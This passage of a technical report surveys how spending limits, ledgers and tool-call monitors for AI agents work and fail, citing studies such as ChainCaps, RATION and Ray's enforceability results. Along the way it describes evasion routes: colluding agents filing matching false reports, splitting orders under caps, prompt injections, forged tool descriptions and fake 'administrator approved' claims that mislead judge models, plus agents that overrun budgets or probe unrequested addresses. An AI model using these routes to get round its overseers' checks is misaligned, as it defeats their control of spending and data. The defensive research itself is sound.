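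CUSUM does worse than the one-day test against some single thefts. If someone takes $60 on one day and nothing afterwards, the one-day test almost certainly raises an alarm, but the CUSUM score rises by about $57.50, which is usually short of the limit, and then drifts back down. A monitor can run both tests, but this roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

Nuclear accountants faced the same choice when they began drawing up balances more than once a year. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* compares several tests on simulated balances, including Page's test, the usual form of CUSUM. It selects the best tests for steady and for abrupt losses, and notes that tests that can decide after every balance take less time on average than tests of fixed length. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* adds that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest, so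 the owner has to decide which losses matter most before choosing a test.

Detecting very large losses does not require careful statistics. Ye and Tan report that a $47,000 loop, apparently the one mentioned earlier, ran for eleven days. It averaged about $4,300 a day, so even a crude daily threshold would have exposed it within a day or two.

Frequent checks bring more false alarms, because each one is another chance for ordinary error to cross the line. The one-day test in the table has a false-alarm probability of 0.135% per day, but over a year the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. A company that runs the test on 100 accounts can expect about 49 false alarms a year. The plain running total is worse, because if the monitor compares it with the three-sigma line every day, the total will eventually cross the line even though nothing is missing.

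The owner can control false alarms from repeated checks by setting the error rate for the whole series. Beedgen's *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* describes a program for nuclear accountants that applies three tests to a sequence of balances at a false-alarm probability the user selects. For CUSUM, the owner can choose the limit that gives the desired average time between false alarms. A higher limit makes false alarms less frequent but delays detection of a real leak.

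### Conservation of flow in computer networks

Network researchers tried to detect routers that attackers had taken over by checking whether the data going in matched the data coming out. A router passes packets of data from one part of a network to the next. The check relies on conservation of flow, which the Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures' *flow conservation* (2004) defines to mean that no point in a network except the source and the destination creates or stores flow. If a router receives 100 megabytes to pass on and sends out only 80, the other 20 are unaccounted for.

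WATCHERS, a protocol that researchers at the University of California, Davis developed from 1997, applied this check to every router. *Detecting Malicious Routers* (Mizrak, Marzullo and Savage, 2004) describes how it worked. Each router counted the bytes crossing each of its links during an agreed period and sent the counts to all the others. Routers then compared the counts from the two ends of each link. If those agreed, they added up the bytes a neighbour had received for forwarding and the bytes it had forwarded. They declared the neighbour faulty if the two totals differed by more than a threshold, which allowed for packets lost to ordinary congestion.

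Hughes, Aura and Bishop (2000) showed in *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* that an attacker could defeat the WATCHERS protocol. They objected more generally that the protocol relied on conservation of flow without sufficiently verifying the assumptions behind it, and they suggested improvements that would make this reliance valid.

One such assumption was that if the byte totals matched, the bytes were the right ones. A router that altered packets, or replaced them with forged ones of the same size, passed the test. *Detecting Compromised Routers via Packet Forwarding Behavior* (Mizrak, Marzullo and Savage, 2007) distinguishes conservation of flow, which concerns only volume, from conservation of content, order and timing. Comparing totals misses the altered packet, just as it misses the $180 payment to the wrong payee.

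WATCHERS also assumed that good routers agreed on the exact layout of the network. Hughes and colleagues described attacks in which faulty routers announced false connections, including "ghost routers". Balancing the accounts for an agent similarly depends on knowing every place where it can use resources. If an agent opens a cloud account that the owner doesn't know about, the compute it uses there is missing from both sides of the equation, so the totals still balance.

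Another weakness was that the routers being checked supplied some of the counts. In an early version, two neighbouring faulty routers could drop every packet and hide it by recording the packets as delivered to one of them. The designers then added separate counters for each destination, which required much more memory. In their 2004 paper, Mizrak and colleagues found a further gap. If two neighbours reported different counts for the link between them, the other routers skipped the flow test and waited for one of the pair to report the other as faulty, which neither did when both were faulty.

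This weakness is less serious for money, because a bank's record does not depend on the agents, but it remains wherever a monitor relies on agents' own reports. If A and B both work for an attacker and their reports are the only record of a transfer between them, they can agree on a false figure. Even when one of them is honest, a mismatch does not show which. If A reports sending 100 GPU-hours' worth of jobs and B reports receiving 20, the mismatch shows only that at least one report is wrong.

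The threshold caused trouble even when the counts were accurate. Mizrak, Savage and Marzullo call a fixed threshold "fundamentally unsound" for this purpose in *Detecting Malicious Packet Losses*. To avoid false alarms, it has to exceed the largest loss that congestion could cause, which lets an attacker drop that many packets unnoticed. Dropping a few well-chosen packets can do a lot of damage. For example, losing the packet that opens a connection typically delays the connection by three seconds or more. They report that work on WATCHERS stopped partly because of this difficulty in telling congestion from an attack, along with the system's overhead and the limits of its detection protocol.

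One solution is to predict normal losses instead of allowing a margin for them. A router drops packets when its buffer is full, so a monitor that measures incoming traffic and knows the buffer's size can estimate which packets were lost to congestion. Any other losses are suspicious. The prediction is imperfect, so the method still needs a threshold, but one that only has to allow for a much smaller error. The method detected very small attacks in a small test network.

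The shop can do the same with its model fees. Its $10 daily error combines two independent errors, $8 from requests that appear on the next day's bill and $6 from the gateway's estimates. If the provider's record gives the time of each request, the monitor can assign every charge to the right day, which removes the $8 error. The running total is then expected to reach three sigma after 13 days instead of 36, with $65 lost instead of $180.

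## Keeping a spending limit true when agents delegate, retry and fail

If one agent makes every payment, a program can enforce a $500 limit by subtracting each payment from what is left. The limit must also hold after the procurement agent divides the money between workers A and B, which may spend at the same time and from different computers. It must still hold if a worker crashes or the network loses a message, in which case a payment may go through without the sender learning of it.

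### Dividing a budget among workers

The simplest protection is Ye and Tan's allocation rule, which says that the workers' budgets for each resource may total no more than the parent's. With $500, the procurement agent might give A $250 and B $200 and keep $50 in reserve. If A finishes after spending $215, its unused $35 goes back into the reserve, where B can draw on it.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a reporter) worked in turn on a shared budget of 100,000 tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and providers charge for model use by the token. The agents' individual budgets never added up to more than the total. But in one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

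These two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Ye and Tan state their conservation law for what agents consume, but their count of zero violations refers to the budgets handed out. A program can always keep the sum of those budgets correct because it sets them itself, but it has much less control over what agents consume.

The monitor checks consumption between actions, because the cost of a model call is known only after the call returns. Suppose an agent with a 40,000-token limit has used 38,000. The check passes, and the next call uses 18,000. The next check stops the agent at 56,000 tokens, but the provider will still bill for all of them. Each worker can overshoot by at most one call, but the total can still be large if many workers are in the middle of expensive calls.

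Telling an agent how much budget remains doesn't ensure that it stays within the limit. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated in their instructions.

Checks between actions are still useful against loops. In another of their experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and 34,606 with no token limit and up to six rounds. The unlimited pair also received no information about its budget, so the experiment doesn't show which difference saved the most tokens. The limited pair solved 52.9% of the problems and the unlimited pair 60.0%, a gap that could be due to chance.

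### What goes wrong in practice

Khan's catalogue gives some idea of how budgets fail outside experiments. Khan chose 21 open-source agent projects, searched their public issue trackers for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 entries. Sixty-three are the confirmed overruns mentioned earlier, and the rest are mostly gaps that maintainers acknowledged and requests for budget features that did not exist.

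Retry loops are the most common kind, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 concern costs that operators could not see properly. In 12, the software had no working limit on total spending, and in 11 the problem arose when an agent delegated to several workers. The rest involve growing prompts or stored data, ignored settings, and images. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with the original categories (Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a bug report, a feature request or a maintainer's comment.

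The largest loss a single user reported was about $2,150. Developers often fixed a bug within a day or two of the report, but by then at least one user had lost money because of it.

Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the search terms, to check whether those terms had skewed the catalogue, and found relevant issues in 12. Only one person classified that sample.

### A budget the program cannot copy

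The delegation failures usually involve a race, in which several workers act on the same balance before any of them has updated it. Khan reproduced one with a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Three workers each saw that 60 units were left and started a model call that cost 23. None recorded the cost until its call had returned, so together they spent 69.

One remedy is to reserve money for each call by subtracting the most it could cost from the balance before sending it. The check and the subtraction have to happen as one step, so that no other worker can read the old balance in between. Programmers normally use a lock for this, which makes the other workers wait.

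Khan's library, written in the programming language Rust, adds a safeguard against forgetting the lock. It gives the budget an affine type, which means a program can hand the budget over but not copy it. When the procurement agent's program splits its budget between A and B, the original ceases to exist. The compiler, which checks the program before it can run, rejects code that gives both workers the same budget or uses the original after the split.

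Khan ran each version of the three-worker program 30 times, with a reservation of 31 units per call.

| Program | Budget | Workers allowed to run | Average spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

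The lock protects the limit as well as the special type does, so the type's only benefit is that a careless programmer gets an error message instead of an overrun. The table also shows that caution can block calls the budget would cover. A budget of 60 was enough for two calls at their real price, but the lock admitted one, and the three-way split admitted none because each share of 20 was smaller than the reservation. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs show how the race works but are not evidence of how often it occurs.

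Reserving in advance also guards against a single expensive call that a check between actions would miss. On a task with a retry loop, Khan compared the library with five existing setups that either counted steps or added up costs after each call. All five exceeded the limit in all 30 of their runs, and the library never did. In a separate comparison, Ye and Tan's software and a locked counter also stayed within the limit when they checked an estimated cost before each call.

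The estimate has to be high enough to cover the real cost, so it ties up extra money. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. A more exact token count brought the reservation down to 1.0–1.1 times the cost but added 0.9–1.7 seconds per call. Neither method gives a firm limit for reasoning models, because providers charge for the hidden text these models generate before they answer, and the usual limit on output length does not cover it.

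The library also works only within a single running program. If A and B run on different computers, they need to exchange messages about the budget, and messages can go missing.

### When the reply to a payment is lost

Zhu and Wang describe how a limit can then fail even though every allocation was correct. The owner authorises two purchases, and the procurement agent assigns one to each worker. B makes its purchase. A sends a payment request, but the network loses the reply. After a while, the program that manages the workers treats A as failed and returns A's unit to the budget. B spends that unit, and then A's original payment completes, bringing the total to three purchases.

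The table shows how the ledger changes during these events. The right-hand column shows what happens if the unit remains a pending charge, meaning it stays reserved because nobody knows yet whether the payment went through.

| Event | Refund after a timeout | Pending charge |
|---|---|---|
| B pays | 1 available, 1 spent | 1 available, 1 spent |
| A sends its payment and gets no reply | 1 reserved, 1 spent | 1 pending, 1 spent |
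| The waiting time runs out | 1 available, 1 spent | 1 pending, 1 spent |
| B asks to pay again | 2 spent | Refused, so still 1 pending, 1 spent |
| A's payment completes and a receipt arrives | 2 spent | 2 spent |
| **Actual payments** | **3** | **2** |

The refunding ledger adds up to two units in every row, so checking the ledger alone finds nothing wrong. Waiting longer wouldn't help either, because until a reply comes, the managing program can't distinguish a payment that never started from one that went through but whose confirmation is delayed.

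### The pending-charge rule

Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the money stays charged until there is proof of what happened. If a signed receipt confirms the payment, the ledger counts the actual cost as spent and releases the rest. For example, if A reserved $40 and the receipt shows $35, the ledger releases $5. If the gateway certifies that the payment did not happen and never will, the ledger releases all $40. If no proof arrives, an administrator can forfeit the $40, and a receipt that arrives later is recorded but releases nothing.

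The words "and never will" are necessary because a gateway could correctly report at noon that it had not seen A's request and then receive it a minute later. Before certifying anything, the gateway therefore installs a fence, an instruction to refuse any request made under the old version of the grant. The fence does not affect a payment the gateway had already accepted, so a fence without the certificate does not justify a refund.

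The ledger has to mark the money for a payment, say $40, as pending before the payment request goes out. If the computer crashes between these two steps, the $40 stays set aside although no payment was made. If the request went out first, a crash could leave a real payment with no money set aside for it.

Retrying a payment after a dropped connection can cause a double payment. To prevent this, the system derives an identifier for each payment from the grant, the payee and the other details, and a retry uses the same identifier. When the gateway sees a repeated identifier, it returns the earlier result without paying again. If the payee or amount has changed, the gateway refuses the request, and a monitor should treat the mismatch as an alert. Two workers could still spend the same money under different identifiers, so the ledger also has to ensure that each unit has only one owner.

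Asking a seller to refund a duplicate purchase can't replace these measures, because the refund may fail or incur a fee, and a purchased credential may still work after it is refunded. Zhu and Wang treat the refund as another action that needs its own authorisation.

### From the ledger to real payments

The six-part ledger equation covers only rights to spend. For real payments, Zhu and Wang rely on the coverage rule and the budget bound. In full, the bound also counts forfeited money, because the payment behind it may have gone through:

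*actual cost of settled payments + maximum cost of pending and forfeited ones ≤ issued*

If agents with a $500 limit have definitely paid $200, with another $40 pending and $10 forfeited, their exposure is $250. They can commit at most $250 more, even though they might have spent only $200.

This bound holds only if the rest of the system meets nine assumptions listed by Zhu and Wang. On the owner's side, they assume that nobody can forge a grant, that the database keeps completed entries through a crash, and that agents have no route around the gateway. They also assume that the gateway recognises what a request will do, however the agent phrases it, and that the software connecting different services passes identifiers on unchanged.

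The assumptions about outside services are harder to meet. Each action must have an enforceable maximum cost, so a model service that can bill more than the reserved amount does not qualify. The gateway must also recognise repeated requests, and its evidence about what happened must be complete and consistent. Zhu and Wang distinguish three levels of support.

| What the owner can get from the service | What the ledger can guarantee |
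|---|---|
| It recognises repeats, refuses outdated requests and answers questions about past ones | The limit holds for real payments |
| It issues receipts, but a repeated request might pay twice | No unsafe refund, though some money may stay locked up for good |
| Only the agent's own report is available | The ledger adds up, but real spending may differ |

### When the network splits

Suppose $20 of the grant is left, A and B run in different data centres, and the connection between them fails. If each may spend the $20 without contacting the other, they can spend $40 in total. When the connection returns, both databases show a balance of $0, which looks correct.

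Better software at either end cannot fix this. While the connection is down, A's records are the same whether or not B has spent the money, so any rule that relies on them must treat both cases the same way. If the rule allows A to pay, A will sometimes spend money that B has already used. Zhu and Wang conclude that money can remain spendable while the connection is down only if it belonged to one side beforehand.

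The procurement agent could give each worker $10 in advance. Both could then keep working while disconnected, but neither could make a $15 purchase even though $20 is left. The agent could instead keep the $20 in one place and have the worker cut off from it wait. Money being transferred between the workers when the connection fails counts as in transit, and neither may spend it until the system has recorded a single decision to accept or cancel the transfer.

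A similar error can occur when branches of a task merge. If A and B both report the same remaining $30, a third agent that adds their reports will count $60. Zhu and Wang's ledger traces each amount to its origin and combines only amounts that do not overlap.

### How far the proofs and tests go

Zhu and Wang proved that the limit holds at every moment in an abstract model, including immediately after a crash and during a split. The model is a precise list of the steps the system may take. To claim the same guarantee for real software, its developers would have to show that everything it does corresponds to a step in the model.

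They also used a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events up to a certain size, and wrote a separate program to explore the same model. In further experiments, they crashed processes that kept their ledger in a database. The limit held under all the crashes, retries, duplicates, splits and late payments they tried. When they put the timeout refund back in as a deliberate mistake, the tests detected it, which shows that they could find this kind of fault. The work involved no language model or payment company, so it doesn't show how often money would get stuck in everyday use.

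### Limits for a whole fleet

Fixed shares of a spending limit become impractical when a company has many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a limit on how often it buys, and the company accepts at most $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Equal shares would be $5,000 per agent, a third of a typical $15,000 order. Without shares, a single alert about rising prices could prompt all 50 agents to buy at once, and the total could far exceed $250,000 even if every order was within its agent's limits.

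Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose one running balance for the whole company. Trusted software outside the agents charges each action for the loss that would remain after cancellations, refunds and other means of recovery. It adds the charge to the balances of the agent, its workflow and the company, and refuses the action if any balance would exceed its limit. The agent doesn't set the charge, so it can't lower the amount by describing a nonrefundable purchase as refundable.

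In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the share varies. The software therefore reserves enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases, which is 52% of the price. For a $15,000 order, it reserves $7,800, although the average loss is only $3,750. After 32 such orders, the reservations total $249,600, and the software rejects the next one.

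Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared this budget with controls that companies already use. The simulated day had 1,000 time steps, and during 50 of them a price alert made the agents much more likely to buy.

| Control | Average exposure compared with the company's limit |
|---|---|
| Cap on each order and rate limit on each agent | 2.4 times |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses at once | 1.03 times |
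| Circuit breaker that sees losses 50 steps late | 2.2 times |
| Irreversibility budget | 0.48 times |

Caps and rate limits, tested together, failed in all 300 runs, while the irreversibility budget failed in none. With a fixed company limit, caps and rate limits were enough for ten agents but did worse as the number of agents grew, and a thousand agents reached 48 times the limit. The circuit breaker, which stops all agents once losses reach the limit, did better than caps and rate limits but could react only to orders that had already gone through.

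Agents can also get around a cap by splitting an order. When colluding agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the caps and rate limits let all of it through. The shared budget admitted $459,000 no matter how finely they divided the transfer, because it tracks total exposure rather than the number of orders.

### The cost in delayed work

The irreversibility budget let all routine orders through before the price alert but only 14% of orders during it. Once the alert had used up the day's budget, ordinary purchases had to wait until the next day. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but the company exceeded its limit in 33% of runs.

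Other adjustments recovered some of the lost work at lower risk. When one workflow bought too much, capping it at 60% of the budget let a neighbouring workflow complete 89% of its work, up from 48%. Allowing an authority to approve up to 50 exceptions brought the completion rate for work after the alert back to 93%, though it added $75,000 of exposure that someone had knowingly accepted.

The simulation probably overstates the delays, because it never returned reserved money after a successful recovery. However, an attacker who controlled an agent could make the delays worse without stealing anything, by reserving as much money as possible and blocking everyone else's purchases.

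### When the charges are wrong

The limit holds only if the charges are high enough. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set them to half their correct value, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger revealed it. Charges four times too high were safe but let through only 5% of the proposed spending. It is better to set charges too high than too low, because an operator would quickly notice the blocked purchases.

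Charges based on ordinary days can also become too low when many agents react to the same event. If a crisis cuts average recovery from 75% to 25%, the average loss is 75% of the price, well above the 52% in reserve. The simulated company then exceeded its limit in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the crisis helped only if the software detected the crisis almost immediately. If detection took five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay of ten steps was as bad as no detection at all.

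Some evidence from outside the simulation supports the assumption that one event can prompt many agents to act. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined published test runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, the instruction produced the same outside action in 84% of the runs. The agents ran separately in a benchmark, so the result shows that they tend to react alike, but it doesn't show how a company's fleet would behave.

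Reserving and confirming a charge took only 2.6 microseconds on one computer that kept the ledger in memory. A ledger that survives crashes takes longer because it must also write each charge to permanent storage, and one spread over several computers takes longer because they have to coordinate. To keep the limit during a network split, the company must either divide the budget between the two sides in advance or have one side stop buying. The procurement agent faced the same choice with the last $20.

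## Rules over sequences of tool calls, and which of them can be enforced

A spending limit depends only on how much the agents have spent, but other rules depend on what an agent did earlier. Suppose worker B reads a settings file that contains the shop's cloud key, because it needs the key to start a server. The server fails, so B writes a summary of the set-up and posts it on a public help forum. The owner lets B read the file, write summaries and ask for help, so the gateway approves all three calls. But the summary includes the key, so anyone who reads the forum can now start servers at the shop's expense.

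In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this failure permission laundering. In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, summarises it together with public figures and emails the summary to a mailing list. Permission laundering can happen in ordinary work, without an attacker. They cite an earlier test that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agent applications.

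### What the monitor has to remember

A filter could search each forum post for the key, but it would miss a key that B had split in two or encoded. A rule such as "no forum posts after reading the settings file" avoids that problem. To apply it, the monitor has to record whether B has read the file, because the same post is allowed before B reads it and forbidden afterwards.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines such a monitor formally. It consists of an initial state and two functions:

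*decide(state, tool, arguments) = (allow or deny, new state)*

*update(state, event) = new state*

The decision function answers each request, and the update function changes the state after other events, such as reading a file. For a $500 limit, the state is the amount committed so far, and the decision function allows a payment only if the new total is at most $500. For the forum rule, the state is a yes-or-no entry that starts at "no". The update function changes it to "yes" when B reads the file, and from then on the decision function refuses forum posts.

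This rule prevents the leak, but it also stops B from asking harmless questions for the rest of the task.

### Revoking tools after an untrusted read

The same kind of monitor can limit prompt injection. Its state is the set of tools the agent may still use. When the agent reads untrusted content, such as an email or a web page, the monitor removes every tool that an injected instruction could misuse. Dongol calls this a fence. In one example, an agent looks up its user's account number and then reads an email containing an instruction to fetch an attacker's web address with the number attached. The monitor removed the fetching tool when the agent read the email, so it refuses the call.

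Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent to prove that a fence prevents leaks of this kind. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. An agent counts as secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. Under this definition, an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting is secure against an injection that requests the calendar, because the reference agent would also send it to someone who asked properly.

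The proof assumes that trusted software fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and that each injected instruction causes at most one call. The moment at which the model acts on an injected instruction must not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies. All calls and reads must pass through the monitor, and the attacker must not see refusals. The theorem does not cover agents that choose each step as they go, as worker A does when it compares sellers.

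If the monitor removes the tools only after the agent has read the email, an injected call can get through first. The monitor should restore the tools only in a fresh session, because in the old one the email is still in the model's context (the text it works from) and the model may still follow the injected instructions.

The drawback is serious for an agent that buys things. A has to read a seller's page before it can buy from that seller, so a fence that removed the payment tool at that point would prevent the purchase. Dongol's security test does not detect this loss because the reference agent loses the tool as well, and a monitor that refused every call would also pass the test.

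The owner could restore the payment tool by approving purchases, but approving "$180 to this seller" is safer than approving "one payment". Dongol shows, for outgoing messages, that an injected call can use up a general approval before the planned call does. If the user instead approves the exact message, an injected call can send only that message.

### Permissions that travel with the data

ChainCaps, built by Jiang and colleagues, is a gateway that limits where each piece of data may go. Whoever sets it up writes a manifest that describes the data sources and what each tool does. The manifest gives each source an initial set of permitted destinations, which can be as specific as one folder or web address.

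When a tool combines several values, ChainCaps computes the permissions of the result:

*B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)*

Here *x₁* to *xₖ* are the inputs, *y* is the output, and *B* is a value's set of permitted destinations. *Pass(t)* is the widest set that tool *t* may give its output. The sign ∩ means that only destinations found in all the sets remain. If the summarising tool adds no restriction of its own, the forum example looks like this:

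| Value | Where it may go |
|---|---|
| Settings file with the cloud key | Owner's screen, cloud provider |
| Error message from the server | Owner's screen, cloud provider, help forum |
| Summary of both | Owner's screen, cloud provider |

Before an outward action, ChainCaps identifies which values contributed to the call and checks that all of them are allowed to go to that destination. The summary is not allowed to go to the forum, so ChainCaps refuses the post, but B can still show the summary to the owner. Rewriting or translating the summary would not make the post allowed, because no step can add to the set of permitted destinations.

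Sometimes restricted data should be sent out. ChainCaps allows this, which is called declassification, by accepting a signed token that permits one particular request with data from particular sources. The token works once, so an agent can't reuse it for a different request.

The language model is harder to track, because the gateway can't see which parts of its context the model used to write a message. ChainCaps therefore keeps one set of permitted destinations for the whole context and narrows that set whenever restricted data enters. Anything the model writes afterwards can go only to the remaining destinations. Once B has read the settings file, ChainCaps would block even an unrelated forum post, as the yes-or-no rule did.

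Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, with five models and three runs of each task. It cut the share of runs in which attacks succeeded from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the ordinary tasks. The attacks that still worked mostly involved writing a script to run later or passing data through typed system commands, where the gateway can't follow the data. Worker B has such a route because it runs its own programs on the server.

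ChainCaps can reduce utility much more than it did on the 26 ordinary tasks. On a harder set of legitimate tasks, it raised false alarms in 45% of cases, or 20% when it cleared the context's limits between tasks. The results depend heavily on the manifest. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and let every ordinary task finish when it used manifests written by experts. It blocked 90.9% of attacks with manifests written using a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3%, and the agents completed half of the ordinary tasks.

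### Limits that rise after a warning

ChainCaps controls where data goes but not how often an agent acts. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service unavailable. RATION, developed at the AI company Perplexity, counts such actions over a whole task.

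RATION uses two kinds of limit. Hard limits come from the user's request, such as "at most $200 per transfer" or "at most three emails", and RATION blocks any call that would break one. Soft limits come from earlier attack-free runs of similar tasks, and cover the number of tool calls, of calls that change data or contact someone outside, and of tokens. RATION sets each soft limit at the 95th percentile of those runs. This report later covers detectors that learn the order of actions as well as their number.

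When a call would exceed a soft limit, RATION holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request. An agent that still considers the call necessary can propose it again. RATION also multiplies the limit by 1.5, so it doesn't interrupt the agent again at the same level of activity. Held calls don't count towards the total.

Each intervention raises the limit by half, so a limit that starts at 10 calls is 10 × 1.5ᵏ after *k* interventions. RATION holds the 11th call and raises the limit to 15, then holds the 16th and raises it to 22.5. After six interventions the agent can make 113 calls in total, and after twelve it can make 1,297. If each call were a $20 purchase, six interventions would allow $2,260 of spending. Under this rule alone, an agent that keeps insisting never reaches a final limit, and the model that reconsiders the call is the same one an attacker may have misled.

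A total spending limit in the user's request would prevent this, because hard limits don't rise. But RATION uses a language model to extract those limits from the request, and if the model's output is still invalid after one retry, RATION runs the task without any of them. The shop would be safer keeping the $500 limit in a ledger that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the request.

Du and colleagues tested RATION and 13 other defences on four benchmarks of prompt injection. On DTap, the hardest, RATION reduced successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, and on the other three it reduced them from between 47% and 63% to at most 1.4%. Without attacks, agents completed almost as many tasks as before. The largest drop was on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, from 68.3% to 63.3%. Adding the controls one at a time on that benchmark shows how much each contributed:

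| Controls in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| + user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + list of tools used in similar tasks | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| + soft limits | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Most of the protection came from the user's own limits. The soft limits stopped some of the remaining attacks but also reduced the number of completed tasks. Du and colleagues repeated this comparison in only one part of DTap, telecom customer service, where the soft limits stopped no further attacks.

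Attackers who knew about RATION did better on the telecom tasks, where they raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. The successful attacks altered the tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%.

RATION can also restrain an agent when there is no attacker. In a very small test of 12 tasks, a requested web page was missing, and most unprotected agents then probed other addresses that the user had not mentioned. This or other unsafe behaviour occurred in 83.3% of runs without protection and in none with RATION.

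### Which rules a guard can enforce

RATION's soft limits guide an agent but don't force it to comply. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which rules a guard can guarantee when it must decide on each call before the call takes effect. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three policies. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, must keep its transfers to each recipient within a daily cap, and must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

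Schneider showed in 2000, as Ray recounts, that a monitor watching an ordinary program run can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. The daily cap is a safety property because a specific payment takes the total over the cap.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is never definitely broken, because a missing confirmation could always arrive later. It is therefore not a safety property. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described edit automata, monitors that can hold back a program's actions and release them later. Such a monitor can enforce the rule by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing both.

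Ray proves that a guard on an agent's calls cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" if it must decide on each call immediately. If the guard allows a payment and no confirmation follows, it can't take the money back. If it refuses, it may have blocked a payment that would have been confirmed. The owner can get most of the benefit from a rule with a deadline, such as "no new payment while an earlier one has gone unconfirmed for an hour". This rule is a safety property, and a guard with a reliable clock can enforce it.

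For Ray, enforcing a rule means that no violation gets through and that the guard never interferes with an agent that complies. A guard can do both exactly when the rule is a safety property and the guard has enough memory to tell whether the history so far is still acceptable. This assumes that the guard can correctly determine every fact about a call that the rule depends on.

| Policy | What the guard remembers | What it has to decide at each call |
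|---|---|---|
| Daily cap for each recipient | Total paid to each recipient that day | Would this payment exceed the cap? |
| Nothing sent after revocation | Whether the user has revoked access | Does this call send anything? |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | The approved list | Does this email contain personal data? |

Software can answer the first two questions exactly, if it has a reliable clock for the cap. The third requires a judgement about meaning, so the guarantee for that policy is no more reliable than the judge.

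A monitor can check even an exact rule only against the events in its log, and delegation can make it unclear what the log should contain. Suppose a rule forbids taking a resource twice without releasing it in between, and an agent hands a resource to a sub-agent. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that the same run satisfies the rule if the log records the release before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes. Before a monitor can check the rule, the owner has to define when a handover counts as a release.

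An owner may also want to check in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. A program can do it for a narrower class, in which counters only rise and each rule compares a single counter with a fixed number. The daily cap and the revocation rule fit this class, but a cap that gives credit for refunds does not.

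### When the judge can be wrong

The judge for the personal-data policy is usually another language model that scores each call, and the guard blocks calls that score above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate calls. The chance of missing at least one violation also grows with the number attempted during a task. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts ten violations gets at least one through about 40% of the time. Even one miss can do lasting harm, because a leaked message or a completed payment may be impossible to reverse.

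Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions, of which 35 were attackers' goals and the rest ordinary requests. When Ray set the thresholds to miss at most 5% of the attacks, every judge had to block everything. At a 10% target, one of the better judges missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. The thresholds were this strict partly because Ray had few attacks to set them with. Ray also gave the judges short instructions without the context of a real task, which may have made legitimate requests harder to recognise.

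Attackers can mislead the judge as well as the agent. Ray added to the instructions a short claim that an administrator had already approved them. For 8 of 11 judges, the share of missed attacks rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Ray also ran an agent with a guard in place, 949 times for each of two judges and 949 times without one:

| Guard | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
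|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 | – | 25.4% |
| Strict judge | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Lenient judge | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |

The strict judge stopped most attacks, but the agent completed nearly a third fewer tasks. The lenient judge reduced task completion only slightly, and its effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

Blocking a call can also change what the agent tries next. In a further test, Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without the strict judge. The attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. A developer therefore cannot tell from recordings of unguarded agents how well a guard will work, and has to run the agents again with the guard switched on.

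## Checking payments against what was authorised

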